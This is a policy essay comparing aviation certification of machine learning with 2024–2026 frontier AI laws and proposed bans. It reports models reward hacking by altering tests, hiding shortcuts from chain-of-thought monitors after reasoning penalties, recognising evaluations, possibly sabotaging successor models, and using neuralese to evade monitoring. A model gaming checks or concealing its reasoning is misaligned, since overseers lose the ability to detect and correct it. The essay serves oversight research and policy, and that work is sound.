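| First AI roadmap | 2024 | 2020 |
| Order of work | Individual products, then general guidance | General guidance, then individual products |
| Route for early applicants | Project issue papers | Special conditions and certification review items |
| Starting point | Low-criticality functions, such as level D advice | Levels C and D |
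| Learning in service | Low research priority | Not accepted |
| Known result by autumn 2026 | Agreed evidence for a level D adviser | Proposed specifications, but no reported approval |

The FAA's strategy is to test ideas on a real product before they become rules. Multicore processors are a good precedent, because authorities learned enough from early projects to merge 24 objectives into ten. But other companies learn little from an agreement on one project, and the FAA admits that uncertainty about acceptable methods makes it harder to bring products to market. It planned to combine several issue papers on the same kind of use into a public position paper by early 2026, but set no date for an advisory circular.

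Recommended Cruise Level, a single system that advises on altitude, is also a narrow basis for general guidance. Joby Aviation, which develops air taxis, uses machine learning in its autonomy software for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS. These tasks resemble finding runways in camera images much more than approximating a known calculation. The FAA has named perception and image recognition as uses it wants to study, but it can't learn much about either from Recommended Cruise Level.

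EASA's strategy gives every applicant the same terms and a list of objectives to plan for, which makes it harder for an authority to demand more of one company than of another. However, the agency could set detailed requirements before it has seen them work. EASA reduced this risk through its studies with Daedalean and the MLEAP project, but those were research, and nobody had to keep the resulting systems working in airline service.

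On the evidence so far, the FAA's method has produced a usable agreement sooner than EASA's, although EASA began earlier. This is one case at the lowest level that still has safety requirements, so it does not show that the FAA will be faster with harder cases. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for manufacturers that would pay for duplicated certification, warn that it would probably make machine learning too expensive to use in aircraft. They propose modest remedies: the regulators would publish the evidence they expect for common uses, run joint projects, and accept each other's findings under the existing agreement between the United States and the European Union.

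### Whether the limits amount to a prohibition

The FAA has no rule against systems that keep learning, but it has no method for approving them either, and EASA does not accept them. *Static vs. Dynamic*, by a commentator writing as flyingforaliving, summarizes the FAA's answer on how to certify such a system as "you don't", at least for now. A critic could say that the authorities have replaced a general obstacle to machine learning with a narrower prohibition, and for these systems that is fair.

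The limit at level C is harder to classify. ED-324 will not be law, and a company could in principle propose its own means of compliance for a level A network, but in Europe, EASA has said that it will not initially accept one. A company that wants a neural network to land an airliner without a pilot's supervision therefore faces something close to an explicit exclusion, even though it appears in guidance.

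Unlike MISRA C's rule against dynamic memory, this exclusion depends on the consequences of a failure. The same network might be unacceptable in an airliner but acceptable in a small drone. For small drones, the FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate even for a system that could cause loss of control. Drones could therefore provide experience with networks that fly the aircraft, which an altitude adviser cannot provide.

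A designer might also try to avoid the limit by adding a conventional runtime monitor that takes over when the network makes a mistake. The FAA's roadmap raises the question of why a designer wouldn't use the backup all the time if it can guarantee safe performance. One answer is that the backup may be safe but less useful, like the railway controller that stops the train whenever there is uncertainty. An airplane on final approach cannot stop, so its backup must be able to land it or fly it away safely. The monitor therefore helps most where a simple and safe alternative exists.

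In 2024 the FAA thought methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029. That looks optimistic because the standard for level C is still a draft. Updating trained models could cause difficulty sooner. At the panel Evans covered, Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby said the industry and regulators need a way to improve these models periodically without full recertification. The FAA's roadmap allows a developer to retrain a network on data collected in service, but every new version has to go through safety assurance. The roadmap has no equivalent of the FDA's change plans.

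## 2024–2026: rules for frontier AI and what the earlier cases suggest

EASA can keep neural networks out of level A functions because airliners need an authority's approval to enter service. Developers of frontier AI models need no such approval in the European Union, California or New York. The laws there require developers to assess serious risks, document them and report incidents. None of these laws forbids a way of building or training a model, though several proposals would.

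### What the frontier laws require

The EU's AI Act imposes some duties on every company that supplies a general-purpose model, such as publishing a summary of the training data. It adds more for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has once its training has used a certain amount of computation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on the largest developers.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
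| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training computation that triggers the main duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | much as in California |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
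| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act, a role much like that of DO-178C in aviation. Each company that signs the code proposes its own limits on risk in advance, and may release a model only if the model stays within them. For aircraft, by contrast, the FAA specifies in its guidance how rare a catastrophe must be. The code also suggests safety measures, including ways to make a model's written reasoning more transparent, but developers choose which ones to use.

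The AI Act's outright prohibitions concern uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill that would have barred the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even that ban was a rule about results, and the final version dropped it.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. In July 2026, two Republicans introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with more duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that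 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would go further by letting the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

Developers are free to exceed the computation thresholds, although people sometimes describe them as limits on AI. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. It would exceed the EU's threshold, which would give its developer extra duties, but not California's. A threshold may still influence design, because a company can stay below it and make a model more capable by letting it calculate for longer each time it answers, which does not count as training.

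### AI that develops AI, and reasoning nobody can read

Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban a level of capability, artificial superintelligence, and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that legislators in Britain have a similar aim and attributes the bills to fears that powerful systems will escape human control. The main objection concerns the definition of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

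Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act comes closer to a technique ban. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop more capable successors, which then do the same. The bill would prohibit this until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Khanna's stated reason is the risk of civilizational extinction, and Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, also wants immediate limits. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called for them in response to a joint statement by heads of state.

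This ban is also hard to define, because developers already use AI for part of the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts that a critic of Anthropic complained that the company's Claude models now lead 26% of its AI development tasks, and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied that this was ordinary business. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that some components of its AI research were becoming automated, with humans still involved, but that AI had not significantly accelerated the research as a whole. A ban broad enough to cover both companies would forbid a lot of routine programming, while one limited to fully automated research might not apply to anyone.

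Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has instead proposed requiring companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Disclosure would not stop anything dangerous by itself, but it might give legislators the facts they need to write a workable definition.

Another worry is reasoning that people cannot read. Today's models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps and using them as input for the next step. A person or a monitoring program can read those steps. A developer could instead have the model pass its internal numbers directly from one step to the next, which researchers call "neuralese". The attraction is that these numbers can hold far more information than words. One word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list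 of 10,000 16-bit numbers can hold 160,000 bits.

In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with an architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if this was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains the report and why it caused alarm.

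In the best-known proposal, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) only ask frontier developers to consider how their design decisions affect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning. They call this ability promising but fragile, and admit that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour. A legal ban on unreadable reasoning would be harder to write, because every model already does a great deal of unreadable calculation before it produces each word, and lawmakers would need to define how much to allow.

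Such a ban might also become outdated. SPARK excluded pointers until its designers found a way to verify them, and researchers may one day translate a model's internal numbers into words. A ban on a named architecture would then prohibit models whose reasoning could be monitored. A rule requiring developers to show that a monitor can follow the reasoning would not have to be rewritten.

### An accidental penalty at Google

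The evidence is better for restricting training that penalises a model's written reasoning. Developers train models partly by scoring their work, and a model may get a good score through a shortcut, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. This is called reward hacking. If developers penalise reasoning that mentions the shortcut, the model may stop mentioning it but continue to take it.

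*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalize shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage of the company's safety report.

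Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

There were more shortcuts, and about four times as many went unmentioned in the reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts and concluded that the training was working.

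This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the scoring had no access to the reasoning, and there the mentions stayed roughly constant. The result also agrees with an earlier experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their monitor caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating with access to the model's reasoning and 60% with access only to its actions. After they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

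Google cites its result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic has had a similar problem. It disclosed in August 2026 that it had exposed written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If careful companies do this without intending to, a rule against deliberate penalties would miss many cases. Requiring companies to record what each scoring program could see, and to report mistakes, would probably catch more.

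Even a narrow ban is open to objections. Companies may want to keep dangerous instructions out of reasoning that users can see, though they could show users a cleaned-up summary and leave the original alone. The ban's limits are also hard to define, because penalising a model's answers changes the weights that produce its reasoning, and so may change the reasoning too.

The case for a ban is still stronger here than for the other proposals, because this kind of training can destroy evidence that reviewers rely on. As with bans on dynamic memory, an inspector could also check the training code for violations, without having to decide what counts as superintelligence.

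### Approval, principles and safety cases

Other reformers care less about which techniques developers use than about who has to prove safety, and when. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safe before sale* (2023) that regulators should treat the most capable models somewhat as the FDA treats new drugs and high-risk devices. Developers would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, and regulators would examine it throughout its development.

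The AI Now Institute, an American research group, also studied the FDA in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) but was more cautious about copying it. It found that the FDA's power comes mainly from controlling entry to the market, since a company will produce evidence if it cannot sell without it. The agency has less leverage once a product is on sale. The record of AI medical devices supports both points, but also shows that an approval requirement does not guarantee strong evidence.

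In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues consider how specific the requirements should be. A specific rule, such as a fixed test protocol, is easier to enforce and makes clear what companies must do, but it can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. A principle, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", adapts better but is harder to enforce. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles because the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are immature, and developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also recommend that regulators supervise developers closely and build up expertise quickly, and they think the rules should probably become more specific over time.

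The plan needs this close supervision because suppliers can struggle with open-ended goals, as they did after Defence Standard 00-55 was withdrawn. Flexible commitments are also easy to weaken. According to Mowshowitz, a critic complained that Anthropic's safety policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot show that risks are low enough. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

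A safety case is one way to apply principles, because the developer has to make an argument that others can attack. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four arguments a frontier developer could make:

- the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe
- it is capable, but outside controls would prevent one
- it could cause one despite the controls, but it will behave as intended
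- AI advisers that have proved credible judge it to be safe

Developers should expect to rely on the later arguments as models become more capable, and those are harder to support.

Critics of safety cases can cite the loss of a British Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe, so they treated the task as a documentation exercise. A company that wants to release an AI model has a similar incentive to look only for evidence that the model is safe.

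Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing frontier developers is premature. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. Cotra wants companies to publish the underlying evidence so that standards can develop. The criticism also applies to approval before release, since an authority would need the same methods.

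### What METR made of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions, consists of eight main claims. These include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder forms.

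The second of these rests partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices also use experience with earlier products, but such experience is weaker evidence when the new product can do things the old one could not. Anthropic lists other limitations, including the possibility that models recognise more often than expected that they are being tested. Unlike a brake, a model that recognises a test might behave better because of it.

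METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this section of Anthropic's report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

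In Clymer's terms, METR accepted the argument from inability but had doubts about the others. That argument is a poor basis for future approvals, because it stops holding as models improve. The review was also fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

METR had already reviewed a different section of Anthropic's February report, on AI that automates research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. Outside review can therefore improve a safety argument before any law requires such review. Neither review suggests that anyone could yet certify a frontier model the way the FAA certifies an airplane.

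### Where the comparison with aircraft and medical devices breaks down

Unlike a medical device, a frontier model has no single intended function. The same model may write poems, repair software and answer questions about viruses, so nobody can list everything it should do. A regulator can more easily list what it must not help anyone do, such as make a biological weapon. This is a reason to set firm limits on outcomes and let developers choose how to meet them. Once a company builds the model into a product with one function, such as a diagnostic device, the usual rules for that product can apply.

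Chatbots also have no bounded operating domain. People can type anything into them, and some deliberately search for inputs that make them misbehave. A service that answered a billion requests a day and gave dangerous help once in 100 million would do so ten times a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, testers would need about 300 million representative requests without a failure, and attackers do not send representative requests. Testing before release therefore reveals little, which favours close monitoring afterwards and stricter conditions where a single failure could be disastrous.

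The best argument for flexible rules is the speed of AI development. Aviation authorities took more than a decade to accept object-oriented software. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. If a committee wrote detailed rules about today's training methods, developers would probably have moved on by the time it published them. Aviation authorities handled multicore processors better than object-oriented software when they revised informal guidance as they learned from real projects.

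Regulators also have few accident statistics for frontier AI. Airbus could cite millions of flight hours and Waymo millions of miles, but frontier models have a short record, catastrophes would be rare, and one model's record only partly applies to the next. A clean record is therefore little reason to relax a rule. Smaller incidents are common enough to learn from, so it makes sense to collect reports of them, as the European and American laws do.

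The risk to people who don't use frontier AI is a reason for stricter rules. Most victims of an airliner crash are on board, so airlines and passengers have a strong interest in safety. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model involved, and its developer would pay for only a small part of the damage. Other technologies can also harm non-users, as when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, so the difference is one of degree.

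The possibility of irreversible harm is the strongest argument for strictness. The FAA can ground an airplane and NHTSA can recall a car, but nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights, and a model that escaped human control might be impossible to stop. The harm could even begin inside the company before release, in which case an approval requirement modelled on aviation would come too late. California partly recognises this by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

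These differences support strict limits on irreversible outcomes, applied early enough to cover internal use, but give little support to detailed lists of permitted methods. Banning a technique makes most sense where the technique itself could cause irreversible harm or would hide the warning signs.

### Lifting a ban on self-improving AI

Khanna's proposed ban is supposed to last only until federal safeguards exist. A law could formally meet that condition by creating an agency. A better test for ending the ban would be evidence that people can still detect and correct mistakes in AI-led research.

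Researchers could plant flaws in work done by AI and see whether reviewers find them. If reviewers caught all of 300 planted flaws, the researchers could be 95% confident that reviewers miss fewer than 1% of flaws of that kind. This might not hold for a model that sabotaged its successor, because its flaws could differ from the ones people devised. Developers would also have to show that they can stop the process and return to an earlier model.

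The ban could make this evidence hard to obtain, because reviewers need AI-led research to practise on. The law could allow small, supervised experiments with a limit on computation, much as the exemption for Zoox limits the number of cars. But these experiments might not reveal dangers that appear only at full scale.

It is less clear who could judge the results. METR came closest in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic gave it extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had written itself and changed since its previous report.

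METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but not most of its reasons. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. A public authority would need the same access, the staff to interpret what it saw, and the power to refuse. It could keep trade secrets confidential, as the FDA does, but the company should not decide which findings other people may check.

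If the law bans AI that improves itself without human control, the most likely workaround is to have an engineer approve every change. Suppose a company's AI systems propose 400 changes a day and a proper review takes half an hour. The company would need 25 people reviewing changes for eight hours a day. With only five, each change would get six minutes. The company would then comply with the wording of the ban while its engineers understood less and less of what they approved.

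Allocating all memory at start-up made software safer as well as easier to approve. A human signature makes software safer only if the reviewer has time to find mistakes and can reject the change. A rule that required measuring how often reviewers catch planted flaws would be harder to satisfy with signatures alone, and it would produce some of the evidence needed to decide whether to lift the ban.
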